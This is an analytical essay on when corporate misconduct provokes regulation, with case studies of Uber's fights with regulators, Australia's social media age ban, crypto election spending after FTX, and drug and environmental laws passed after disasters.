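The regulator, eSafety, has at least been open about the poor results, and it now has more power. In October, 凤凰网's *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (2026) reported that the government had raised the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$109.2 million and allowed eSafety to demand documents and question current and former employees. The communications minister said then that she expected legal action against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

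The High Court also began hearing two challenges to the law on 3 November (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney, argues that the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit, an American discussion site, raises similar objections and says it does not belong on the list. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey had moved towards similar laws by June, a month before the regulator published its evaluation.

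## When did Uber's political tactics work, and when did they fail?

Uber and its smaller rival Lyft won most of their American fights over whether they could operate, but lost some over the terms. Appeals to their passengers worked best against rules that would have made rides scarcer or more expensive, and worst when a rule promised to protect passengers or when drivers' hardship had become a public issue. Journalists later exposed some of Uber's secret tactics, but by then most states had written their laws.

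### Launching first and asking later

Uber began in San Francisco in 2010 as an app for ordering a licensed car with a chauffeur. In 2012 Lyft and another start-up, Sidecar, let private drivers carry passengers in their own cars, and Uber soon copied them. Cities had long limited the number of taxis, set their fares and checked their drivers. The companies argued that taxi rules didn't apply to them because they sold technology, not transport.

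Uber faced an early test in Washington, D.C. In January 2012 the head of the city's taxi commission, Ron Linton, ordered an Uber to a hotel where his inspectors were waiting. They fined the driver $1,650 and impounded the car, as Dissent's *When Uber Came to Town* recounts. Uber kept operating. That July a council member proposed setting the minimum fare for cars like Uber's at five times the taxi minimum. Uber asked its customers to object. They sent about 50,000 emails, and the council dropped the proposal.

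In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use the title phrase for businesses whose plans depend significantly on changing the law. Such a company starts in a legal grey area, grows until it is "too big to ban", and then mobilises its users. The order matters because banning a service before it starts disappoints hardly anyone, while banning it a year later takes it away from thousands of voters. In the meantime, the company needs enough money to subsidise cheap rides and pay fines. It also needs a quick way to reach its users, and Uber could put a petition in the app they used to order a car.

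Valdez (2023) finds in *The politics of Uber* that the company often adapted to rules while contesting them, including in New York, Madrid and Berlin. In New York, for example, its drivers held city licences, which required fingerprints.

Whether the method is an abuse depends partly on which rules it breaks. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that companies' defiance can give democracies useful feedback. Limits on taxi numbers, for example, protected the owners of existing taxis and left many neighbourhoods with poor service, which officials had tolerated for decades. But officials can learn from defiance only if they can see it, and Uber sometimes deliberately hid what it was doing. Uber's open campaigning is also disputed. Public Citizen's *Disrupting Democracy* (2016) accused the company of turning money into power over local governments. The Institute for Free Speech's *Is Uber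 “Disrupting Democracy”?* replied that these were standard advocacy practices and that Public Citizen used most of them itself.

### Why passengers defended the company

Politicians usually worry about a big company because it lobbies them, funds campaigns or might move jobs elsewhere. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2019) describe another source of influence, which they call platform power. When people rely on an app every day, politicians hesitate to regulate it because they expect its users to be angry. A company in this position has less need to influence policy out of public view and may even want a public fight.

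A company's alliance with its customers depends on where they vote. Uber's passengers mostly live in the cities that regulate it, while the customers of Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes, are mostly visitors. Culpepper and Thelen think this difference helps explain why many cities have treated Airbnb more strictly.

Uber's alliance with its customers is likely to break when an issue sets their interests against the company's, or when people start thinking as citizens instead of consumers. In Denmark, taxi companies suggested that Uber was cheap because its drivers evaded tax. The largest union, 3F, paid for comic videos in which a driver called Poul Uberman discovers that he is undermining the welfare state. The videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber left in April 2017, after a new law required fare meters and seat sensors.

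Everyone is both a consumer and a citizen, so this theory can explain almost any result after the fact. Comparing fights over similar rules in the same place is a better test.

### New York changes its mind

In the summer of 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed letting large ride-hailing companies grow their fleets by only 1% for about a year while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed 25-minute waits. It also spent about $3 million on advertising, some of it aimed at Black and Latino residents outside Manhattan, whom taxi drivers had often refused to serve. Uber also used its advertisements to point out that taxi owners had donated heavily to the mayor. Around 100,000 customers emailed or tweeted City Hall.

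De Blasio backed down on 22 July. The Nation's *Uber Wins a Battle With New York, Now It's War* reported that the council had shelved the cap for at least four months. The city's study, published the following January, found that ride-hailing was not the main cause of slower traffic, and the city dropped the proposal.

On 8 August 2018 the same mayor got a stricter cap when the council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing most new for-hire vehicle licences for a year. The council also told the city's taxi commission to set minimum pay for drivers. Uber had again urged its customers to object, and the ride-hailing companies had offered $100 million to help struggling taxi owners if the city dropped the cap.

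Uber lost in New York in 2018 even though it had more customers than in 2015, so the number of customers was not decisive. By then, the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, and six professional drivers had killed themselves within months. The price of a taxi medallion, the permit to operate a yellow cab, had fallen from over $1 million to under $200,000. Seidl (2022), in *The politics of platform capitalism*, concludes from the New York case that the success of regulation depends on how broad the coalition behind it is, and that the stories people tell about an issue affect who joins. In 2015 Uber could present the fight as passengers against taxi owners, but by 2018 its opponents included many drivers.

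The 2018 cap also took less away from passengers, because it left more than 100,000 vehicles on the road. Uber was only partly to blame for the taxi drivers' losses. A 2019 New York Times investigation found that reckless lending had inflated the price of taxi medallions and that city officials had promoted their sale.

### Austin loses to Texas, and California sides with the companies

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, voted 9 to 2 to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber had already mocked the rule's main sponsor, Ann Kitchen, by adding a "Kitchen's Uber" option that offered horse-drawn carriages. Uber and Lyft then collected signatures to force a referendum on replacing the rules, and threatened to leave if they lost.

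The companies spent more than $8 million, or more than $200 for each of the about 38,500 votes they won, while their opponents had less than $200,000. The companies lost by 56% to 44% on 7 May 2016, and both suspended their services two days later.

Uber and Lyft got the rules they wanted from the state instead of from Austin's voters. In May 2017 Texas passed a law that removed cities' power over ride-hailing and required background checks but not fingerprinting. It passed by about three to one in the House and two to one in the Senate. The law overrode the Austin voters' decision, and both companies returned to the city on the day the governor signed it.

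The fight in California was over employment. A 2019 law, AB5, made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or unemployment insurance. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies responded with a ballot measure, Proposition 22, which kept their drivers as contractors but gave them some benefits. The measure is worded as a defence of workers. According to Bisom-Rapp and Coiquaud (2026), its text states that recent legislation threatens drivers' flexibility and that their freedom to work as contractors needs protection.

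The companies spent about $205 million campaigning for Proposition 22 in California, ten times as much as the unions opposing it. They used some of the money to buy space in mailed voter guides whose names suggested a left-wing publisher. In August 2020, a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat drivers as employees. Both prepared to shut down in the state, but an appeals court gave them more time. Proposition 22 passed that November with 59% of the vote.

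The companies' financial advantage was far larger in Austin, where they lost, than in California, so money can't explain the different results. Turnout might, since only about 17% of Austin's voters took part in the May referendum, while California voted in a presidential election. The subject of the rules probably mattered too. Fingerprint checks promised to make passengers safer, which set passengers' interests against the companies', whereas employment rights would have protected drivers, possibly at passengers' expense. Culpepper and Thelen had made a similar point about Amazon, whose customers have little reason to object to harsh warehouse conditions that make delivery cheap. Thelen discussed the California fight as a case of platform power in Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers’ rights in California*.

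### When mobilised passengers ask for more

Individual fights might not be typical, so Wen, Walker and Yue (2024), in *By the People and for the People*, compared American states between 2012 and 2019. They recorded when each state legalised ride-hailing and scored its rules from 0 to 4, with one point each for requiring extra insurance, fingerprint checks, a commercial licence and an annual vehicle inspection. They then looked at whether the ride-hailing companies had asked passengers to sign petitions to the state government and how many lobbyists the companies had hired.

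In years when the companies mobilised passengers, a state was more than four times as likely to legalise ride-hailing, but its rules were also about 75% stricter. A state that would otherwise have had two of the four protections would have had three or four. More lobbying was also associated with faster legalisation, but with weaker rules.

One obvious objection is that companies call on their customers when they are in trouble, and a state that gives them trouble is likely to write strict rules anyway. To address this, Wen and colleagues used protests by Airbnb hosts to predict where Uber would mobilise passengers. This method works only if the causes of those protests had no other connection with ride-hailing laws. A state suspicious of Airbnb may well be suspicious of Uber too, so the researchers don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

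Still, some details support their interpretation. Petitions were linked to stricter rules only where passengers could edit the message they sent to legislators. Some passengers apparently wanted Uber to be both legal and safer, and told their representatives so. The companies may have noticed, because their petitions peaked in 2015 while their lobbying kept growing. By 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states.

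### Was there a backlash at all?

The public plays a small part in the best-known study of Uber's American politics, *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018). Collier, Dubal and Carter examined cities, state legislatures and courts, and found that Uber first ignored the existing rules and then got separate, more favourable ones, while taxis remained under the old ones. They call this "challenger capture". Ordinary regulatory capture serves established companies, but here the newcomer mostly prevailed over them.

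The main conflict was between Uber and the taxi industry. Passengers and drivers had little power and depended on others to speak for them, often Uber, which chose the cause and wrote the petition. Most protests by drivers attracted fewer than 30 people, partly because drivers rarely meet and want different things. When drivers in San Francisco tried to strike during the 2016 Super Bowl, anyone who kept working could expect higher fares because fewer cars would be available. Unions and lawyers took up the drivers' cause, but they had their own interests. Some unions wanted drivers to be employees, while others accepted contractor status in return for a chance to represent them. *Labor Platforms and Gig Work*, an earlier working paper by the same researchers, attributes the permissive rules to this kind of politics, in which concentrated interests compete and other groups speak for passengers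 and drivers.

*Uber Über Regulation?* found that 31 of the 40 largest American cities approved ride-hailing, although established taxi interests made approval somewhat less likely. Many officials evidently thought the new service was better, and they did not simply do what the taxi industry wanted.

Between 2009 and 2019, cities issued 130 bans on ride-hailing, but taxi companies and drivers had demanded many of them. This is a serious problem for any account that attributes the rules to public anger at an elite. Austin fits such an account better because voters there rejected an expensive campaign. New York in 2018 also fits better, though organised taxi drivers and a sympathetic mayor were responsible for much of the outcome there.

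### Greyball, London and the Uber Files

In March 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to avoid inspectors. Staff looked for people who kept opening the app near government offices, or whose credit cards were linked to police credit unions. The app then showed those people cars that didn't exist, or cancelled their rides. Uber said the tool also protected drivers from violent customers, but within a week promised to stop using it against regulators.

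Portland, Oregon, found that in December 2014 Uber had used software to block 17 accounts and refuse 29 ride requests from the city's inspectors. The US Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry but never announced charges over the software. Uber's use of it became public in March 2017, too late to influence most state ride-hailing laws, because 34 states had already passed theirs by August 2016. The revelation also didn't stop Texas from passing its law less than three months later.

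It had more effect in London. In September 2017 the city's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, citing problems with how the company reported serious crimes, checked drivers and explained Greyball. More than 850,000 people signed a petition supporting Uber. The company kept operating while it appealed, and its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, apologised. In June 2018 a court gave Uber a 15-month licence with conditions, after it had changed its managers and begun reporting crimes directly to the police.

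The authority refused Uber a licence again in 2019 because unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber won that appeal too. The regulator, which could withhold Uber's licence, got the company to change its behaviour without any change in the law.

The largest leak came in July 2022. Mark MacGann, formerly Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe, gave The Guardian 124,000 documents from 2013 to 2017. They showed that Emmanuel Macron had privately helped the company when he was France's economy minister, and that staff had used a "kill switch" to cut off office computers during official raids. Uber blamed its former leaders. Its co-founder Travis Kalanick had resigned as chief executive in 2017, which made the documents easier to dismiss as history.

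Campaigners used the Uber Files to support an EU law on platform work, but the European Commission had proposed it seven months before the leak. EU governments adopted the law in October 2024 and had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform controls the work. It is weaker than the original proposal because it lets each country decide what counts as control, whereas the proposal listed criteria for the whole EU. The leak may have helped the law survive, but evidently didn't strengthen it. In Britain, drivers won a minimum wage and paid holidays in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled on a case that two of them had started years before the leak.

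Customers could punish Uber more directly by no longer using it. In January 2017 hundreds of thousands did so within days, after accusations that it had undercut a taxi drivers' protest against President Trump's travel ban. But many switched to Lyft, which wanted much the same laws, so the boycott did little to weaken the industry's position.

### Are passengers safer?

Background checks without fingerprints miss some people. In 2017 Massachusetts ran its own checks on about 71,000 drivers whom ride-hailing companies had already approved, and rejected 8,206, or nearly 12%. Those rejected included 51 registered sex offenders and many people with suspended driving licences. Uber complained that the state had looked back further than the seven years the company's checks usually covered.

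Massachusetts used name-based state checks, so its results support thorough checks by a public agency more than they support fingerprinting. Fingerprint checks rely on FBI records, which often leave out how a case ended, so an innocent person can lose a job. Uber had said that fingerprinting would keep too many drivers away, but it was already operating in New York, where fingerprinting was required.

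Uber has reported 12,522 serious sexual assaults in the United States between 2017 and 2022. In August 2025 The New York Times reported from sealed court records that the company had received complaints of sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 trips in those years. Uber said that about three-quarters of these concerned less serious behaviour, such as comments on someone's appearance. Americans took about 6.3 billion Uber trips in the period, so there was one reported serious assault for roughly every 500,000 trips and one complaint for about every 16,000. Both figures exclude unreported assaults and include some cases in which the accused was a passenger.

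Fingerprint checks can stop only people with a criminal record. The Times found that attacks were more likely late at night and near bars, and that most victims were women and most attackers were men. Matching women with female drivers or recording rides would address that pattern more directly than fingerprint checks.

Juries have disagreed about Uber's responsibility for assaults on passengers. In September 2025, a San Francisco jury found the company negligent but decided this had not caused the assault in that case. In February 2026, a federal jury in Phoenix found no negligence but ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million because it considered the driver the company's agent. Thousands more cases are pending.

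Safety also depends on how people would otherwise get home. Using Uber's own data, Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis estimated in 2021 that ride-hailing had reduced American traffic deaths by 4% and alcohol-related ones by 6%. John Barrios and two co-authors had found that deaths rose by about 3% after ride-hailing arrived, perhaps because it put more cars on the road. Anderson and Davis's result is more convincing because they could measure how much people used Uber in each area, not just when it started there. After Uber and Lyft left Austin, about 45% of their former passengers in one survey said they had switched to a private car for the kind of trip they had last taken with the companies. If some of them drove after drinking, the dispute over fingerprints made the roads more dangerous, and the companies share responsibility because they chose to leave.

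### What New York's pay floor did

New York's minimum pay for drivers took effect in February 2019. It aimed to give them $17.22 an hour after expenses, counting the time they spent waiting for passengers. For each trip, the formula added $0.631 per mile and $0.287 per minute, then divided the total by the share of working time that drivers spent with passengers, which was 58% at the time.

A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes therefore earned at least (4.73 + 8.61) ÷ 0.58, or about $23. If drivers were busy 70% of the time, the minimum would fall to about $19. This gave the companies a reason not to fill the streets with empty cars, because they could pay less per trip if drivers spent less time waiting.

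The economists James Parrott and Michael Reich, who designed the formula, had estimated that 85% of drivers would get a raise. With Dmitri Koustas, they reported in 2020 that pay had gone up and that passengers were not waiting longer. But they were evaluating their own proposal, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the cap on new vehicles, which had begun six months earlier. As a side effect of the formula, Uber and Lyft started locking drivers out of their apps at quiet times, which raised the recorded share of time spent with passengers because some of the waiting no longer counted. In 2025 the city changed its rules to limit these lockouts.

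Proposition 22 guarantees California's drivers 120% of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a trip and finishing it. In 2021, when the state minimum was $14 an hour, a driver who was logged on for ten hours and busy for six was guaranteed 6 × $16.80, or $100.80. That is about $10 for each hour logged on, before expenses, which is less than the minimum wage. The measure added 30 cents a mile towards expenses, and many drivers earned more than the guarantee from fares.

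Texas passengers kept their service, but the state's law did nothing for drivers' pay. In 2025 Human Rights Watch accused seven American platforms, including Uber and Lyft, of using algorithms to extract labour while avoiding their legal obligations (Sathuluri, 2026, *Why Gig Platform Wage Theft is a Governance Crisis*). The organisation's survey covered only 127 workers in Texas, so it is better evidence of how drivers can be underpaid than of what most drivers earn.

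### Who enforces the rules, and do they last?

New York's rules do best of the American ones on the five tests. The pay floor fits the hazard, because unpaid waiting was a large part of the problem, and the taxi commission gets detailed trip records that it can use to check compliance. The cap is less precise, because it limits the number of vehicles, while congestion depends on when and where they drive. It also makes existing licences more valuable by keeping them scarce, much as the old limits did for taxi medallions, and some drivers have to rent a licensed car from someone who got a licence earlier. The state's charge on trips into crowded areas, introduced in 2019, deals with traffic more directly.

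The Texas law gave passengers a wide choice of low-cost services, but it moved oversight from cities that wanted stricter checks to a single state agency. London had the strongest regulator, but courts there twice decided that Uber had improved enough to stay.

All of these arrangements have outlasted the anger, and Proposition 22 was designed to last. The legislature needs a seven-eighths majority to amend it, and California's Supreme Court upheld it in July 2024. Drivers' unions eventually pursued gains without overturning it, and in October 2025 the state gave drivers the right to bargain collectively while remaining contractors. The companies, a union and legislators made the deal, with little say from the passengers Uber had so often called on for support. In return, the companies got a cut in the insurance they must carry for passengers hurt by uninsured or underinsured motorists, from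 $1 million to $60,000 per person.

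## When does elite conduct backfire, and when does anger lead to good rules?

Misconduct by a technology elite seems most likely to backfire when its opponents can get a decision the companies can't block, such as a ballot measure or a supermarket's refusal to stock a product. Exposing the misconduct alone is often not enough. How good the resulting rules are depends mostly on how well they fit the hazard, and anger is a poor guide to which rules will fit.

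| Case | Conduct | How it came out | Other causes | Rules adopted | Result on the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | General Motors hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader | Press reports, then a Senate hearing in 1966 | Rising road deaths; a decade of safety research; a bill already before Congress | Federal safety standards and recalls | Harm: lower. Cost: acceptable. Fit: good for standards, weaker for recalls. Regulator: capable, but courts and Congress limited it. Durability: good |
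| Nuclear power | The Atomic Energy Commission kept quiet about failed cooling tests | Press reports in 1971, then long public hearings | Accidents; distrust of government; high interest rates; slower growth in demand | A separate regulator; better training and inspection after 1979 | Harm: safer plants, but probably more deaths overall. Cost: high for half-built plants. Fit: poor at first, good after 1979. Regulator: capable. Durability: about 50 years, now weakening |
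| GM crops | Exporters mixed GM soya into ordinary shipments; Monsanto's advertising misled people | Mostly in the open | Mad cow disease; few benefits for shoppers; farm interests | A halt on approvals, then strict approval, tracing and labels in Europe | Harm: little prevented. Cost: low in Europe, perhaps high abroad. Fit: poor. Regulator: capable, but governments deadlock. Durability: good |
| Social media | Facebook stayed silent about a data leak and about its research on teenagers | Former insiders, in 2018 and 2021 | Edward Snowden's disclosures; a rich campaigner; worry about teenagers | Privacy laws; a $5 billion penalty; Australia's age limit | Harm: a modest gain in privacy, none yet clear for children. Cost: heaviest for small firms. Fit: good for data, doubtful for age limits. Regulator: slow in Ireland. Durability: good so far for privacy |
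| Ride-hailing | Uber launched without permission and hid from inspectors | Mostly in the open; press reports on the software in 2017 | Taxi owners; drivers' hardship; traffic | Permissive state laws; a cap and a pay floor in New York | Harm: better pay in New York, passenger safety unclear. Cost: low for passengers. Fit: good for the pay floor. Regulator: strong in New York and London. Durability: good |

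### Which conditions make conduct backfire?

The Atomic Energy Commission suffered great damage from proof that someone had hidden a risk. But Europeans turned against GM crops without proof that Monsanto had concealed a danger, and Texas passed the law Uber wanted soon after the press exposed the company's software.

A recognisable culprit makes a better story, as the president of General Motors found when he apologised on national television. But the Atomic Energy Commission faced a backlash even though few Americans could have named its head, and Uber won regulatory fights in state after state while its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, was famous.

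It also helps if the issue doesn't divide the parties. Nobody in Congress voted against the car safety law. But the Facebook scandal didn't divide voters by party either, and Congress still passed no general privacy law. California's legislature, by contrast, passed strict employment rules for Uber's drivers largely along party lines.

Companies are more vulnerable when their customers have little reason to defend them. European shoppers gained almost nothing from GM soya, while Uber's passengers sent tens of thousands of emails on its behalf. New York was an exception, capping Uber's fleet in 2018 even though the company had many customers there. Customers seem to defend their access to a product more than they defend the company that sells it. The New York cap left existing vehicles on the road, and the first car safety standards let drivers keep using their cars. Drivers turned against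 the regulator over the 1974 seat-belt interlock, which prevented cars from starting until seat belts were fastened.

In every successful backlash, the industry faced an organised opponent, but organisation was not enough to win. Taxi owners were organised and lost in most American states, and campaigners for GM labels lost public votes in California and Washington. Winning campaigners usually had access to someone who could act without the industry's consent. Alastair Mactaggart could put his privacy measure on the ballot, five European governments had enough votes to block new crops, and London's transport authority could refuse Uber a licence.

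That last pattern is based on how the cases turned out, so they can't also test it. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of them, which leaves many explanations that fit equally well. All five cases also involved a large public reaction. A fairer test needs a scandal after which the industry grew stronger.

### How crypto recovered from FTX

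The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 met most of these conditions. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a familiar face in the news, a jury convicted him, and few Americans depended on crypto. Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* recounts that prosecutors also accused him of steering tens of millions of dollars in illegal contributions to both parties to influence crypto regulation, though they dropped that charge. The main missing condition was bipartisan agreement, since Democrats and Republicans drew different lessons from the fraud.

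Two years later the crypto industry was one of the biggest spenders in American elections. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, got most of its money from the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The crypto industry could decide the fate of the Senate* (Moore, 2024) reports that crypto super PACs had spent $120 million by late September 2024, more than any outside group except the main ones backing Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Molly White, a writer critical of the industry, puts the total for that election cycle at $130 million (White, 2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) gives $200 million, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts.

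Fairshake first made an example of a critic, spending more than $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat in California's Senate primary. Fortune (2024) reported that she lost in March 2024 and blamed an "onslaught of billionaires", and that a spokesperson for one of the crypto super PACs thanked her for the credit. Fairshake's advertisements rarely mentioned crypto, so they gave voters little reason to think about FTX.

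Fairshake supported candidates from both parties, including Democrats in close Senate races in Arizona and Michigan. It also spent small sums on candidates who were sure to win, which rewarded allies and improved its win record. In Ohio it spent about $40 million, by Semafor's count, to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and it claimed credit almost immediately.

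In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value against the dollar. The Senate vote was 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour. The act requires issuers to back their tokens with safe assets, and the industry wanted the law because legal recognition would encourage people to use stablecoins. The act does little to stop an exchange from taking its customers' deposits, as FTX did. The Securities and Exchange Commission also largely gave up regulating crypto, according to LPE Project's *The results of the crypto bro elections*.

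It is less clear how much of this the spending caused. Porter finished a distant third with about 15% of the vote. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won by 11, so he might have lost without it. Trump's appointees carried out the commission's retreat. In May 2024, months before the general election, 71 House Democrats voted for a broader crypto bill. But Fairshake had by then helped to defeat Porter and still had plenty of money, so the threat of more spending could have influenced those votes.

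The industry's next big bill, the Clarity Act, would have settled how the government regulates digital assets. In the Senate Banking Committee's May 2026 vote, all 13 Republicans supported it and Democrats opposed it 9 to 2, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). The full Senate blocked it in September. In November, Brown won a seat back even though crypto groups had spent about $64 million trying to stop him.

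White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, an overall success rate of 91%. If each competitive race had been a coin toss, Fairshake's candidates would have won at least 10 of the 18 about 40% of the time.

Crypto had become more partisan by then. Fairshake and its affiliates spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats in 2026, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Lang and Price (2026) reported in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* that some progressive candidates in Democratic primaries successfully attacked opponents over their crypto ties. But Democrats did well across the country, so Brown's victory is no better evidence of a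 backlash than his earlier defeat was of crypto's power.

Fairshake's record from 2024 to 2025 is still a serious counterexample. Open spending by an industry that had recently been through a notorious fraud brought no visible punishment for nearly two years, and the industry got a law it wanted.

### What happens to rules made after a shock?

*Policy Shock*, a 2017 collection edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues, examines what democracies did after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some governments tightened standards or reorganised agencies, while others made cosmetic changes that disguised inaction.

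Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, listed conditions that make significant regulatory change more likely after a crisis. Change is more likely if officials had already worked on reforms that opponents blocked, if the harm was severe, if there were clear villains and victims, and if people feel that it could happen to them. A persuasive account of the crisis and a series of similar events also help. A villain is therefore only one factor. BP was a very clear villain after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, but Balleisen tentatively suggested that the American response was limited or cosmetic.

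In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) worry about the opposite error, in which the public demands too much. They start from the finding that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples. When one person voices alarm, others take it as evidence and repeat it. Some who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to look callous. Each repetition makes the danger easier to bring to mind, so the alarm can keep growing without any new facts.

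Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a dump holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 newspaper stories and a residents' campaign led by Lois Gibbs turned local worry into a national emergency. The government moved hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up such sites. The Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting a law before the publicity, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund. Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody had proved Love Canal dangerous and that the money would have saved more lives elsewhere.

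Kuran and Sunstein were right that Superfund's priorities reflected publicity more than measured risk, but they probably underestimated the risk. In 2011 the economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found that babies whose mothers lived near a Superfund site before its clean-up had a 20 to 25% higher risk of birth defects. Kuran and Sunstein say they chose examples that illustrated their theory well, so the examples can't show how often cascades produce bad laws. They accept that cascades sometimes do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

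In a review of Sunstein's later book, Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues argued that people's cultural values explain their fears better than mental shortcuts do. In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural influence itself results from people's limited ability to judge risks. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a democracy can't simply dismiss the public's views of risk as errors.

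The dispute over GM crops shows that both sides have a point. Later evidence gave little support to Europeans' health fears, and appeals to values don't change that. But wanting to know what is in one's food, or to have a say before it is sold, isn't a factual error.

### Two drug laws and two disasters

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* describes a "tragedy narrative" among scholars, in which a dramatic event angers the public, and elected officials respond with regulation. The American drug law of 1938 fits this narrative only partly. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children in the autumn of 1937, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, but Congress had been holding hearings on a new law since December 1933, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been asking for one.

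The deaths sped up a stalled bill and led Congress to add its most important drug provision, which required companies to show the FDA that a new medicine was safe before selling it. The manufacturer hadn't tested whether its medicine was poisonous, and no law required it to, so it had no test results to conceal. A disaster can therefore lead to a strong rule even without deception.

The 1962 amendments help show whether exposed conduct can do the same without a disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly about high prices and misleading advertising. He had a bill and a recognisable industry to blame, but three years later the bill was losing momentum. In July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, and Congress passed the amendments that year. Tantibanchachai recounts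 in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that the FDA had never approved the drug, because its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence. But the company seeking approval had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant, in loosely supervised trials.

Exposing elite conduct was evidently not enough to produce a law in this case. But a sudden disaster isn't always necessary. The Facebook leak and General Motors's investigation of Nader both helped produce laws without one, though road deaths were already rising when the company's detectives began investigating him.

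Only some of the amendments' requirements addressed the hazard. Companies had to give the FDA detailed plans for trials and keep records of who received a drug, which dealt with what had gone wrong. They also had to prove that a medicine worked. That rule wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, but it was useful against ineffective drugs, which experts later judged to be about 40% of those introduced between 1938 and 1962. The amendments left out Kefauver's main proposals on prices.

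The loss of useful drugs may have been large. The FDA had been approving an average of 46.2 new drugs a year, and in the following decade it approved 15.7 a year. If 40% of the earlier drugs were useless, about 28 a year were worth having, so the drop to 15.7 must have included some useful ones. Other changes in the industry may explain some of the difference.

Thalidomide also delayed the regulation of medical devices. Congress had been planning to regulate them in the early 1960s, but it concentrated on drugs and didn't pass a device law until 1976, according to MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* (2023).

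### What makes the rules good?

A ready proposal helps explain why a law passes quickly, but it doesn't ensure that the law is good. Europe's privacy law and the American car safety law both drew on years of work. So did FOSTA, the 2018 law against sex trafficking websites, which may have added to the harm. Legislators can also ignore the better parts of a draft once a disaster has shifted their attention, as they did with Kefauver's proposals on prices.

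A capable agency makes more difference after the law has passed. New York's taxi commission could enforce its pay floor because it had detailed trip records, and the FDA's Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market under the weaker law of 1938. But officials at the FDA, as at other agencies, also had ambitions of their own. Reason Foundation's *The conquering bureaucracy*, a review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, emphasises how they used opportunities to extend their influence. Europe's food safety authority has plenty of expertise, but the law it applies singles out plants by how breeders made them rather than by their traits.

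The best explanation is that anger leads to good rules when they address the cause of the harm rather than mainly target the industry people are angry at. Car standards made crashes easier to survive, and the reforms after Three Mile Island improved operator training. By contrast, after TWA flight 800 exploded in 1996, fear of terrorism led the government to tighten airport security, which Kuran and Sunstein estimate cost more than $6 billion a year. Investigators eventually blamed fuel vapour exploding in a tank. The new measures may even have caused deaths by persuading some travellers to drive.

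This explanation is partly circular, since fit to the hazard is one of the five tests. It is still relevant to the other four, because rules that fitted the hazard generally also reduced harm. Nuclear power is the important exception, because its later safety rules fitted the danger inside the plant but not the harm from substitute fuels. Balleisen advises policymakers to consider such trade-offs explicitly after a crisis and to review the rules later. He also raises the idea of a permanent, independent body to investigate crises, like the one that investigates American plane crashes. Such a body could find the cause before legislators settled on a remedy.

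### When the industry loses, it often changes the venue

An industry that loses in one place often asks a higher level of government to override the local rules. Uber and Lyft lost a vote in Austin, then got the rules they wanted from the state of Texas. Food companies failed to stop Vermont's GMO labeling law, then got a federal law that let them use a scannable code. After California passed its privacy law, technology companies began to support a federal one, as long as it replaced California's.

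A company that faces no rules can oppose all of them. Once one state has passed a strict law, the company has reason to want a weaker national law that overrides it, so it can truthfully say that it supports regulation. It can also reasonably argue that complying with 50 different state laws is expensive.

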